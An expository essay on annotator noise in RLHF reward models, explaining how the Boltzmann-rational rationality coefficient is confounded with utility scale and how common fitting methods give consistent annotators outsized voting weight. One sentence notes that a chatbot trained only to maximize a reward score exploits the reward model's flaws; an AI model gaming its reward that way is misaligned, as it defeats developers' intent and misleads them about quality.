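# Annotator noise and utility scale in Boltzmann-rational preference models

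## From noisy choices to utilities

A reward model is a program that scores the answers of an AI system, such as a chatbot, by how much people prefer them. To build one, developers ask annotators to compare pairs of answers and fit the scores to the annotators' choices. They then train the AI system to produce answers with high scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The same annotator may choose differently when shown the same pair again. Developers usually account for this by assuming that a person picks the better answer more reliably when the difference in value between the two is larger. Under that assumption, how often a person chooses an answer measures how strongly they prefer it, but it also depends on how carefully they judge.

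*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A user asks whether the chatbot knows who the South African president is. The preferred answer names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the user should check a recent source. The other answer, from a different model, is "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018.

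Suppose two annotators each judge this pair 100 times, with enough other work in between that they forget their earlier verdicts. Both want a correct answer equally strongly. One is careful and picks the Ramaphosa answer 95 times. The other is hurried, skims the text, and picks that answer 62 times.

### Pairwise preference data and utility

A record of pairwise preference data consists of a prompt, two answers and a label for the preferred one. Some developers also collect the strength of the preference. Anthropic's early work on its chatbot Claude used an eight-point scale that ran from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. But almost everyone reduces the labels to "chosen" and "rejected" before fitting, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF. This discards any report of how strongly the annotator felt, so the strength of a preference has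 to be inferred from the pattern of choices.

An answer's utility is a number representing how good one annotator considers it. The utility gap is the difference between the utilities that one annotator assigns to the two answers in a pair. As Train writes in the textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, utility "has no natural level or scale", so the choice of unit is arbitrary. We set the gap in favour of the Ramaphosa answer to 1 for both annotators.

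### The Boltzmann-rational model

The model that connects utilities to choices uses the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This function turns any number into a probability. It equals 0.5 at zero, climbs towards 1 for large positive numbers and falls towards 0 for large negative ones. In the Boltzmann-rational (or logit) choice model, annotator i chooses answer a over answer b with probability

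P(a over b) = σ(β_i[u_i(a) − u_i(b)]).

Here u_i is the annotator's utility and β_i is the rationality coefficient, which multiplies the annotator's utility gaps. At β = 0 the annotator chooses at random. As β grows, the annotator comes closer to picking the better answer every time. The careful annotator's 95 comes from β = 3, since σ(3 × 1) ≈ 0.95, and the hurried annotator's 62 comes from β = 0.5, since σ(0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.62. Other gaps give the following chances of picking the better answer.

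| Utility gap | β = 0.5 (hurried) | β = 1 | β = 3 (careful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 62% | 82% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 95% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 95% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

The middle column is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which most reward models use. It is the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 for everyone. Chess ratings work in much the same way. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared video clips one or two seconds long. The paper likens the difference in predicted reward between two clips to the difference in Elo points between two chess players, which estimates the chance that one beats the other.

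*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) reviews experiments in which people face the same options repeatedly and often choose differently. It also describes one of the most robust findings in psychology, that people judge two stimuli more accurately the further apart they are, such as in brightness or loudness. Similar results hold for favourite colours and for gambles. These findings are good evidence for the model's general shape, a curve that rises with the gap between options, but they don't show that the curve is logistic or that β is the same for everyone.

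A more theoretical argument does lead to the Boltzmann form. It assumes that a person's choices are, on average, within some margin of the best option. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this description, the Boltzmann distribution has the maximum entropy, meaning that it adds no further assumptions about how the person chooses. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) proves this and shows that each margin corresponds to exactly one β, with a smaller margin for a higher β. The argument justifies the form of the curve for one person but gives no reason to use the same β for two people whose margins differ.

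### From choice frequencies to gaps

Developers have to run the model backwards, from choices to utilities. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which selects the utilities under which the observed labels were most probable. For a single pair the calculation is short. Suppose an annotator picks answer a in k out of n judgments, and let g be the gap to estimate, with β fixed at 1. The logarithm of the probability of these labels is

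k ln σ(g) + (n − k) ln(1 − σ(g)).

Its slope with respect to g is k − nσ(g), which is zero when σ(g) = k/n. The best estimate is therefore the gap at which the predicted frequency equals the observed frequency p = k/n. Solving for g gives

gap = ln[p/(1 − p)].

A frequency of 0.73 means odds of 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. A frequency of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, and the logarithm of 19 is about 2.94. Raising the frequency by less than a third therefore almost triples the utility gap. At 0.99 the gap would be 4.6. Near 1, small differences in frequency produce large differences in fitted utility, and the gap is also harder to estimate. With 100 judgments, its standard error is about 0.23 at a frequency of 0.73 and about 0.46 at 0.95.

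If an annotator picks the same answer every time, no finite utility gap fits the data, because p/(1 − p) is infinite. With more than two answers, the fitted utilities are finite only if, however the answers are divided into two groups, each group contains an answer that has beaten one from the other group. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that under this condition the data determine the utilities up to an added constant. The constant doesn't matter, because adding 10 to every utility leaves the gaps unchanged.

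Real datasets almost never contain 100 judgments of one pair. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) contrast two uses of the Bradley-Terry model. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 chatbots, or over 26,000 per chatbot. In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so developers compute the reward from features of the text, which a language model supplies as a long list of numbers. If the reward is a weighted sum of these features, the fit becomes an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. Forty pairs that each set a correct answer against an outdated one then provide roughly as much information as forty judgments of a single pair. As with a single pair, the more regularly annotators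 favour a feature, the larger the utility that the fit attaches to it.

### Where the logistic curve comes from

Economists usually derive the logit form from a story about random errors. On each occasion the annotator compares u(a) + ε_a with u(b) + ε_b, where the two ε terms are fresh, independent errors, and picks the answer with the larger total. Let the errors follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which the probability of a value below x is exp(−e^(−x)). With a gap of g in favour of a, the annotator picks a whenever ε_b is smaller than ε_a + g. For a given value x of ε_a, the probability of this is exp(−e^(−(x+g))). Averaging over all values of x, with the substitution t = e^(−x), gives

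∫₀^∞ e^(−t) · e^(−t·e^(−g)) dt = 1/(1 + e^(−g)) = σ(g).

Multiplying the errors by a factor s has the same effect as dividing the utility gap g by s, so the choice probability becomes σ(g/s) and the rationality coefficient β is 1/s. A low β therefore means large errors. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* gives the variance of each error as π²/(6β²). The careful annotator's errors therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.43, and the hurried annotator's about 2.6, compared with a utility gap of 1.

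The Gumbel distribution is used partly for convenience. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone used normally distributed errors, which produce a very similar curve that has no simple formula. As Train's chapter *Logit* (2003) recounts, the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the logit formula in 1959 from an axiom about choice probabilities, A. Marley showed that Gumbel errors lead to it, and the economist Daniel McFadden proved the converse in 1974.

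### What the noise may stand for

The derivation requires errors but does not specify their source. The hurried annotator may misread an answer or click too soon, while their preference stays the same. The preference itself may also change. A person who likes brisk answers in the morning may want fuller ones after lunch, and neither choice is then a mistake. Train's textbook gives a third interpretation, in which the choice is fully determined and the noise represents whatever the researcher has not observed. If an annotator cares about tone and the reward model has no feature for tone, perfectly consistent choices will look random to the developer.

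The noise may also represent differences between people. McFadden (1976, *Quantal Choice Analysis*) points out that one person who draws a new utility function for every choice is formally equivalent to a series of people with different, fixed utility functions who make one choice each. For example, if 60% of choices favour option A, every person may choose A with probability 0.6, or 60% of people may always choose A and the rest always B (Si, 2026, *Is Complexity the Problem?*).

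This ambiguity affects real labels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers comparing summaries in one project agreed with each other about 73% of the time, as did screened, paid labelers in another project. If all pairs were alike, this agreement rate would arise if each person independently picked the better answer with probability 0.84. It would also arise if nobody made mistakes and 84% of people preferred one answer while 16% preferred the other. The fitted gap is about 1.65 in both cases, but a developer would want to remove the minority labels as errors in the first case, whereas in the second they are the only evidence of what 16% of people prefer.

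Alós-Ferrer and colleagues stress that an analyst can infer nothing about preferences, not even their direction, from choices without assuming something about the distribution of the errors. If an annotator's momentary utility gap between a and b is +1 on 60% of occasions and −5 on the other 40%, the annotator chooses a most of the time, although b is better by 1.4 units on average. The logit model excludes such cases by making the noise in the gap symmetric. Symmetry is a reasonable default, but no amount of choice data can confirm it.

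### How developers use the fitted reward

Once trained, the reward model replaces the annotators. The chatbot answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Reward models are imperfect, and a chatbot trained only to maximize the score will exploit their flaws. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the chatbot's earlier behaviour, and they choose its strength, τ. In the solution given by Liu and colleagues, the ideal chatbot's probability of producing each answer is its earlier probability multiplied by e^(r/τ), where r is the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the chatbot on the labels without a separate reward model, but it makes the same Bradley–Terry assumption.

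Both the sign and the size of the fitted gap matter in this formula. Suppose τ = 1 and a chatbot initially gives the Zuma answer and the Ramaphosa answer equally often. Trained on the careful annotator's fitted gap of 2.94, it would give the Ramaphosa answer 19 times as often as the Zuma answer. The hurried annotator's labels yield a gap of ln(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.49, and a chatbot trained on that gap would give the Ramaphosa answer only 1.6 times as often. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly. That is enough for picking the best of several finished answers by one person's standards, but not when training trades reward against a penalty or when a developer has to weigh one person's gap against another's.

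Both annotators in the example have a true gap of 1, but the fit triples it for one and halves it for the other because it assigns β = 1 to each. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes a single fixed β as the standard approach. Letting β vary does not by itself reveal the true gap, because choices between two options determine only the gap relative to the noise, as *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) observes. In the South African president example, a developer could look up the facts and conclude that the hurried annotator was making mistakes. There is no such check for the two short poems about an optimistic goldfish in Lambert's lecture. Suppose one annotator picks the first poem 95 times in 100 and another picks it 62 times. The first annotator's larger fitted gap could reflect a strong preference for the poem,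 or a slight preference and very consistent judgment.

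## Why choices reveal only consistency multiplied by utility

Collecting more labels will give a developer a more precise estimate of the 95%, but it will not show whether the first annotator loves the goldfish poem or merely judges it steadily. This is because, in the Boltzmann-rational model, many combinations of consistency and utility give any set of choices exactly the same probability.

### The proof

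Take an annotator with rationality coefficient β and utility u, and let k be any positive number. Divide the coefficient by k and multiply every utility by k. For any two answers a and b,

(β/k)[k·u(a) − k·u(b)] = β[u(a) − u(b)].

The logistic function receives the same number as before, so every choice keeps its probability. The probability of a whole dataset is the product of its labels' probabilities, so it is also unchanged, whichever pairs the dataset contains and however often the annotator judged them. Maximum likelihood therefore cannot distinguish the two descriptions. A Bayesian analysis will produce separate estimates of β and u, but the labels provide information only about the product β·u, and the prior determines how that product is divided. The same argument holds for Thurstone's normal curve and for choices among three or more answers, because in each case the utilities enter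 only after multiplication by β.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a preference model identifiable if an infinite, exhaustive set of labels would be enough to recover a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. A model can meet this standard even if one annotator's scale is unknown, because tripling every reward leaves the best behaviour the same. The unknown scale becomes a problem when a developer compares the rewards of two people.

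In the South African president example, the careful annotator (β = 3) chooses the better answer 95.3% of the time and the hurried one (β = 0.5) 62.2%. Given unlimited labels, a fit with β = 1 returns gaps of 3 and 0.5, so two people who care equally about the facts come out sixfold apart. Other coefficients explain the same frequencies equally well:

| Assumed β | Gap that explains 95.3% | Gap that explains 62.2% |
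|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.08 |

The two annotators can be in different rows. If the first has β = 6 and the second has β = 0.5, their utility gaps are 0.5 and 1, so the second cares twice as much despite having the smaller fitted utility.

The same ambiguity appears when researchers infer the payoffs of a game from the players' moves. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) point out in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* that a highly rational player in a low-stakes game is indistinguishable from a highly irrational one in a high-stakes game. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) concludes that any claim about the "right" degree of randomness is vacuous until someone fixes the scale of the rewards. The paper adds that in RLHF the scale of the learned reward and the strength of the penalty matter only through their ratio. With a single annotator,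 a developer can therefore undo a tripled reward by tripling the penalty strength τ. With two annotators and one chatbot, no value of τ works for both. For example, τ = 3 brings the careful annotator's fitted gap of 3 back to an effective 1, but it also shrinks the hurried annotator's gap from 0.5 to 0.17.

Setting β = 1 is thus a choice of unit. Bierlaire warns in *Note on the scale parameter* that a parameter still exists even if the data cannot determine it, and that this is particularly important to remember when applying the model. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) uses another convention, describing a reward as a weighted sum of several scores and requiring the weights to add up to 1. The labels then determine the level of noise, because this requirement fixes the reward's scale by assumption. Kaufmann and colleagues likewise note that estimating a rationality coefficient requires a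 calibration reward function whose values the developer already knows.

### Asking the same question again

A developer could check for noise by showing each annotator the president pair twice, far enough apart that they have forgotten their first verdict. An annotator who picks the Ramaphosa answer with probability p gives the same verdict both times with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 91% for the careful annotator and 53% for the hurried one, only slightly above the 50% expected from coin tosses. The test seems to measure noise directly, without reference to utility.

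But p is σ(β × gap), so the rate of self-agreement depends on the same product as before. An annotator with β = 1 who cares half as much about the facts would also repeat the verdict 53% of the time. If A is the rate of self-agreement, then an annotator who favours the Ramaphosa answer has

p = ½[1 + √(2A − 1)].

A is therefore determined by p, but it is less informative because it doesn't show which answer the annotator favours. Asking ten times instead of twice doesn't separate consistency from utility, because the probability of every sequence of verdicts depends on p alone. If annotators remember their earlier verdicts, they will agree with themselves more often than the formula predicts, which makes the product look larger than it is.

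Repeated judgments can, however, help explain why researchers comparing summaries agree with each other 73% of the time. If each person judges the same pair twice, they will agree with themselves 73% of the time if everyone makes random mistakes, and 100% of the time if their preferences are fixed but differ from person to person.

More generally, let p_i be the probability that person i picks answer a, and let m be the average of p_i over everyone. Two people chosen at random agree with probability 1 − 2m + 2m². The average rate of self-agreement is 1 − 2m + 2E[p_i²], where E is the average over people. Self-agreement exceeds agreement between people by twice the variance of p_i, so the two rates are equal only if everyone has the same p_i. If some people usually pick a and others usually pick b, their preferences must differ, since no positive coefficient can reverse a preference. If everyone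 usually picks a but with different probabilities, people may differ in how much they care, in how consistently they judge, or in both.

There is good evidence that one person's choices vary. In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007) analysed experiments in which people chose repeatedly between products described to them. In one experiment, 328 people each made 32 choices between two pizza delivery services. The researchers point out that in such experiments some people choose A over B, then choose B over A after A has been improved and nothing else has changed. They also warn that data with only one choice per person provide almost no information about lasting differences between people.

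### What one annotator's choices do determine

An annotator's choices still identify their ranking of the options, even though β and the scale of utility are confounded. For any positive β, the annotator picks a over b more than half the time exactly when u(a) is greater than u(b).

An annotator's choices also reveal the ratios between their own utility gaps. The logarithm of the odds (log-odds) of choosing a over b equals β[u(a) − u(b)], so dividing the log-odds for one pair by the log-odds for another cancels β. Suppose that in a second pair one answer is more politely worded, and that both annotators have a true gap of 0.5 in its favour. The careful annotator picks the polite answer 82% of the time (log-odds 1.5), and the hurried one picks it 56% of the time (log-odds 0.25). Their log-odds for the president pair were 3 and 0.5, so both sets of labels show that the right president matters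 twice as much as the polite wording. The labels don't show whether politeness matters more to one annotator than to the other.

Economists use such ratios to work out how much people will pay for a feature. Keane and Wasi (2016), in *How to Model Consumer Heterogeneity?*, fitted a logit model to an experiment on pizza delivery and found that hot delivery raised utility by 0.76, while each extra dollar lowered it by 0.08. Customers were therefore willing to pay an extra $9.50 for hot delivery. If they had all chosen twice as erratically, both estimates would have halved and the amount would still be $9.50.

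Virk and colleagues tested how accurately ratios can be estimated when the assumed scale is wrong. Their method infers both the payoffs and the level of noise in a simulated game, but the user must specify the overall size of the payoffs in advance. They tried sizes from a tenth to ten times the true value. The estimated noise was wrong by the same factor as the assumed size, but the error in the estimated relative importance of the payoff's components stayed small.

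These ratios can be recovered only if the pairs vary the features separately, as *The Missing Coefficients* makes explicit. If the more polite answer were always 50 words longer, no analysis could separate a preference for politeness from a preference for length. The ratios also depend on the assumed shape of the curve. A developer who assumed Thurstone's normal errors would calculate a ratio of about 1.8 instead of 2 from the careful annotator's 95.3% and 82%.

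The most demanding condition is that β is the same for every pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) examines a model in which each pair has its own multiplier, because people attend more closely to some comparisons than to others. The careful annotator, for example, might care equally about the president and the politeness but find the politeness pair harder to judge. In this model, any utilities fit the labels perfectly if they rank the options in each pair the way the annotator usually does. The paper also proves that if people can lean towards one option by default, regardless of its merits, any utilities can fit, including ones that reverse the ranking. It concludes that a larger reward model or more labels of the same kind cannot solve the problem without some restriction that separates reward from attention and defaults.

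### Scale and taste in choice modelling

Researchers in marketing and transport encountered this confounding long before anyone trained a reward model. They fit logit models to choices among products, routes or medical tests, where each option has attributes such as price and quality. They call a person's weights on these attributes "tastes" and the rationality coefficient "scale".

In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere addressed the common mistake of comparing coefficients from two groups or data sources as if they shared a scale. In their procedure, the researcher first fits a model to each source separately. The researcher then fits one set of weights to both sources, multiplied in one of them by a factor λ, and tries different values of λ to find the best fit. If this joint model fits almost as well as the separate ones, the researcher concludes that the tastes are the same and that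 λ measures the difference in scale. For example, weights of 2, 1 and −3 in one source and 1, 0.5 and −1.5 in the other match perfectly with λ = 0.5.

The method has had some success. *The Structure of Consumer Taste Heterogeneity in Revealed vs. Stated Preference Data* (Keane and Wasi, 2013) reports that surveys and real purchases often yield different coefficients for the same attributes, yet many studies cannot reject the hypothesis that the weights are equal up to a common factor. But a group that cares half as much as the other about every attribute and chooses just as consistently would also produce λ = 0.5. The test can show that two groups make the same trade-offs, but interpreting λ as consistency requires the further assumption that they share the same utilities.

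Later researchers wanted to go further and measure scale person by person. Louviere and others had argued that much of the apparent variety in tastes was really variety in scale, with some people simply choosing more randomly than others. Fiebig and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the journal *Marketing Science* in 2010, built a model that allows for both. In one version, person n weighs the attributes by

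s_n(w + d_n),

where w is the average set of weights, d_n is the person's own deviation from it, and s_n is a positive number that moves all the weights up or down together. The deviations follow a normal distribution and s_n a lognormal one, which is lopsided and never negative.

The researchers compared this model with two simpler ones, one without s_n and one without d_n, on ten datasets of choices about genetic tests, cervical smear tests, mobile phones, pizza deliveries, holidays and charge cards. Two standard criteria that penalize extra parameters always favoured a model with scale differences, either the full model (seven datasets) or the one with scale differences alone (three). Scale differences alone accounted for 71% of the possible improvement in fit for mobile phones and 40% to 66% for the medical tests, but only 13% to 23% for pizza, holidays and charge cards. Fiebig and colleagues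 tentatively suggested that people differ more in scale when the options are complex.

They also traced the better fit to two kinds of participant. In the larger pizza experiment, about 7% of people always chose the service with fresh ingredients, and about 8% always chose the cheaper one. Other people's choices hardly responded to the attributes, so a model of purely random choice often described them better than the standard model did. A large s_n can represent the first kind of participant and a small s_n the second.

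To check whether the criteria were reliable, Fiebig and colleagues simulated 80 datasets with varied tastes, half with scale differences and half without. One criterion gave the right answer in 68 of them. But the simulated people followed the distributions that the models assume, so the result shows only that the criterion can tell one shape of distribution from another. It doesn't show that a real dataset with that shape got it from differences in consistency. Fiebig and colleagues state that varying the scale of the errors is observationally equivalent to multiplying all of a person's weights by a common factor.

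### What a fitted scale parameter measures

Hess and Rose (2012) argued in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that the two cannot be separated, because a model estimates only the product of scale and taste. They did not deny that people differ in scale, but a model that lets all the weights vary together already covers those differences. If adding a separate scale factor improves the fit, it does so because the product of two distributions has a more flexible shape than either alone.

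They demonstrated this with a Danish experiment in which 2,197 people made 17,020 choices between two routes that differed in travel time and cost. They fitted models with and without a lognormal scale factor, and with different assumptions about the weights on time and cost. The table gives each model's log-likelihood, where a number closer to zero means a better fit.

| Distribution of the weights | Without scale factor | With scale factor |
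|---|---|---|
| Normal, independent | −9,663.6 | −9,367.5 |
| Normal, correlated | −9,654.0 | −9,347.3 |
| Lognormal, independent | −9,462.8 | −9,326.5 |
| Lognormal, correlated | −9,326.7 | −9,323.9 |

The scale factor improves the fit by about 300 points when the weights are normal, which earlier researchers would have taken as proof of scale differences, but the improvement almost disappears when the weights are correlated lognormals. The product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal, so the scale factor adds no new distribution shapes. Hess and Rose attribute the remaining difference to simulation error.

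The two models that score about −9,326.5 and −9,326.7 fit the same choices almost equally well. The first contains large and highly significant differences in scale. The second has no scale factor and instead lets people who care more about time also care more about cost. Which explanation the results appear to support depends only on the researcher's assumptions.

Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, explain that an estimated scale parameter can capture correlation between preference weights from sources other than scale. Consider households choosing appliances. People who respond strongly to rebates may also respond strongly to cheap loans, which creates a positive correlation between the two weights. People who dislike borrowing may prefer rebates, which creates a negative correlation. Differences in scale add another positive correlation. If the overall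 correlation is 0.3, the data cannot show how much comes from each source.

A model with ten attributes has 45 correlations between weights, and the usual version of the model by Fiebig and colleagues represents all of them with a single scale parameter. That parameter captures as much of the correlation as it can, whatever the source. For example, annotators who use a chatbot for work may care more than others about accuracy, clarity and sources, and a scale parameter would represent their stronger preferences as greater consistency.

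Hess and Train argue that even when the restricted model passes every test, researchers can conclude only that they cannot reject the hypothesis that the correlations match what scale alone would produce. They list published claims to have separated scale from taste and consider all of them mistaken. Davis, Burton and Kragt, in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, found similar misreadings in the literature and used two experiments to show that reported coefficients change with arbitrary choices of normalization.

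The model's defenders have largely stopped claiming that it separates consistency from utility, but they still support using it. Keane and Wasi, who both helped to create it, accept that some researchers may prefer to see it as just another flexible distribution of weights, and they defend it on practical grounds. In a pizza experiment with 178 people, it improved the log-likelihood from −1,403 to −1,372 with two more parameters than the standard model, and it did better than a more general model once they penalized extra parameters. It captures people who care about a single attribute and people who seem to care about none. However, Keane and Wasi are less enthusiastic than they were, because the more general model did clearly better in two of their three case studies. When they compared experiments with supermarket purchases, they found that both kinds of extreme behaviour were much rarer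 among people buying real pizzas. Labelling pairs of answers is more like the experiments than the shopping, so developers should probably expect both kinds among their annotators.

Hess and Rose say researchers can try to explain differences in scale using observed characteristics of the person or the task, or add a separate measure of each respondent's engagement. They caution that even then, the estimate may partly reflect something else. Fiebig and colleagues had tried the first approach, using participants' characteristics and measures of task complexity, with little success.

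The practical defence is strong for market research. To forecast sales, a pizza chain needs to know only how often people will choose each pizza, which depends on the product of scale and taste. The forecast is the same whether a customer who always buys the cheaper pizza is short of money or just very methodical. But a developer who combines several annotators' preferences can't give equal influence to people who care equally without knowing their utilities separately from their consistency. Even a model that predicts every choice frequency perfectly doesn't provide that information.

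## How an annotator's noise becomes voting weight

Suppose two careful annotators (β = 3) prefer answer A to answer B by a utility gap of 1, while hurried annotators (β = 0.5) prefer B by the same gap. If everyone's preference counted equally, three hurried annotators would outvote the two careful ones. Under the usual ways of combining labels, it takes 8, 13 or 45, depending on how much more influence the method gives to consistent annotators.

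### Effective weight

Let g_i be annotator i's utility gap in favour of A, which is negative if they prefer B, and let Δ be the gap that a method produces for the whole group. Suppose a careful annotator prefers A by some gap, and hurried annotators each prefer B by the same gap. The careful annotator's effective weight is the number of hurried annotators needed to bring Δ to zero. A weight of 6 means one careful person balances six hurried ones who care as much. We assume everyone labels the pair equally often, and often enough for the observed frequencies to match the probabilities p_i = σ(β_i g_i).

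The simplest method is the pooled fit, which fits one reward function to everybody's labels with the coefficient fixed at 1. For a single pair the result depends only on the overall share of labels that favour A, so σ(Δ) equals the average of the p_i. The two sides balance when that average is one half, or

Σ(p_i − ½) = 0.

Each annotator therefore contributes p_i − ½. Near zero, the logistic curve is almost a straight line with slope ¼, so this contribution is about β_i g_i/4. The fitted gap is roughly the average of β_i g_i, so an annotator's weight near indifference is proportional to β_i. Researchers often leave this factor out. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) also defines the pooled probability as an average over annotators' logit choices, but sets the noise scale to 1 for everyone to keep the analysis simple.

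A developer can instead fit a separate reward function for each annotator and add them up. Each fit returns β_i g_i, so each annotator's weight is again proportional to β_i, this time for gaps of any size.

The third method, the shared-reward fit, estimates one reward function for all annotators together with a separate rationality coefficient for each. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares several models of this kind, including one in which the probability of a choice is σ(γ_u(s_i − s_j)), where the s are the items' scores and γ_u is annotator u's coefficient. Such models deliberately give inconsistent annotators less influence. Suppose the developer already knows every true coefficient, leaving aside the algorithms that estimate them. The log-likelihood per label is

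Σ[p_i ln σ(β_iΔ) + (1 − p_i) ln(1 − σ(β_iΔ))],

and setting its slope to zero gives

Σβ_i[p_i − σ(β_iΔ)] = 0.

Near indifference both terms in the bracket are close to straight lines, so the bracket is about β_i(g_i − Δ)/4. The equation becomes Σβ_i²(g_i − Δ) = 0, with the solution

Δ = Σβ_i² g_i / Σβ_i².

The weight is now proportional to β². One factor of β arises because careful annotators' labels lean further from 50%, and the other because the fit treats each of their labels as stronger evidence. A careful annotator who counted as much as 6 hurried ones in the other two methods now counts as much as 36.

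To give every annotator the same weight, a developer would have to fit each annotator separately and divide each result by that annotator's true β. This recovers g_i from β_i g_i, but the developer can't infer β_i from choices alone.

In the pooled fit, an annotator's weight is also proportional to the number of labels they supply. A hurried annotator who labelled six times as many pairs as a careful one would therefore have about the same overall influence near indifference. In the shared-reward fit, they would need 36 times as many labels to have the same influence. In separate fits, extra labels make an annotator's estimate more precise but don't increase its weight.

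### Counting the same people four ways

Each of the two careful annotators chooses A with probability σ(3) ≈ 0.9526, which is 0.4526 above one half. Each of the n hurried annotators chooses A with probability σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.3775, which is 0.1225 below one half. B wins once the hurried annotators' total shortfall, 0.1225n, exceeds the careful pair's total excess, 2 × 0.4526 = 0.9052.

| Method | Two careful annotators contribute | Each hurried annotator contributes | Break-even n | B wins from |
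|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fits divided by true β | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 | 2 | n = 3 |
| Pooled fit | 2 × 0.4526 = 0.905 | 0.1225 | 7.4 | n = 8 |
| Sum of separate fits | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0.5 | 12 | n = 13 |
| Shared-reward fit, known β | 2 × 3 × 0.4526 = 2.715 | 0.5 × 0.1225 = 0.0612 | 44.3 | n = 45 |

The break-even number is twice the effective weight of one careful annotator. In the pooled fit, this weight is 3.7, compared with 6 near indifference, because a careful annotator who already picks A 95% of the time can't pick it much more often. For the same reason, the weight in the shared-reward fit is 22 instead of 36.

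With n = 10, ten people want B and two want A, all by the same amount, so the true average gap is 0.67 in favour of B. The pooled fit also favours B, but only by 0.11. The average of the separate fits favours A by 0.08, and the shared-reward fit favours A by 0.47. The shared-reward fit is furthest from the true average even though it uses the most accurate information about everyone's noise, the true coefficients.

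Unequal weights don't always distort the outcome. When the gaps are small, the pooled fit and the average of separate fits both come to the mean of β_i g_i, which equals

mean(β) × mean(g) + cov(β, g),

where cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. If careful and hurried people have the same mix of preferences, the covariance is zero and the result has the right sign. Noise then only shrinks the fitted gap. In the example with ten hurried annotators, the mean of β is 0.92 and the mean gap is −0.67, so the first term is −0.61. The covariance is +0.69, which is enough to reverse the sign. The shared-reward fit has the same property with β² in place of β. A developer should therefore worry most when the people who label less consistently also want something different, for example because they read the language less fluently or use the chatbot for other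 purposes.

### When squaring the coefficient makes sense

The shared-reward fit weights annotators appropriately if they all have the same utilities. Suppose they all have the same gap g, and the developer wants to estimate it as precisely as possible. Near indifference, the log-odds estimated from m labels have a standard error of about 2/√m, or 0.2 for 100 labels. Dividing the log-odds by β gives an estimate of g, with a standard error of about 0.067 for a careful annotator and 0.4 for a hurried one. The most precise average weights each estimate by the inverse of its squared standard error, so the careful annotator gets (0.4/0.067)² ≈ 36 times the weight of the hurried one, the same ratio as in the shared-reward fit.

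Giving the careful annotator's labels more weight is reasonable for the question about the South African president, because both annotators want the correct answer and the careful one's labels are better evidence of what it is. It isn't reasonable for the two goldfish poems if the annotators have different tastes. The method treats a hurried reader's preference for the second poem as an imprecise measurement of the careful reader's preference for the first, because its formula contains only one reward.

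Equal weights, however, make the result less precise. With two careful and three hurried annotators, the corrected gaps add up to −1, so B should win. If each annotator judges the pair 100 times, this sum has a standard error of about 0.75, nearly all of it from the hurried annotators. Even a developer who knew the true coefficients would pick the wrong answer about one time in eleven.

### A pooled fit as an election

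Most developers use the pooled fit, usually for many answers at once. It then behaves like a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. In a Borda election, each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank lower. The equivalent for labels is an answer's average chance of being chosen over another answer drawn at random from the same pool. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to a mixed population ranks answers in order of this average chance.

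Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof for the case in which each answer can receive any reward. At the best fit, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to each answer's reward is zero. This requires the predicted win rate of every answer y to equal its observed win rate:

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y over z).

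Here z runs over the answers in the pool and r is the fitted reward. The left side increases whenever r(y) does, so an answer with a higher win rate must have a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper on tournaments by Ernst Zermelo. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) extends it to fits with a penalty on large rewards. The penalty adds a term proportional to r(y), but answers with higher win rates still get higher rewards.

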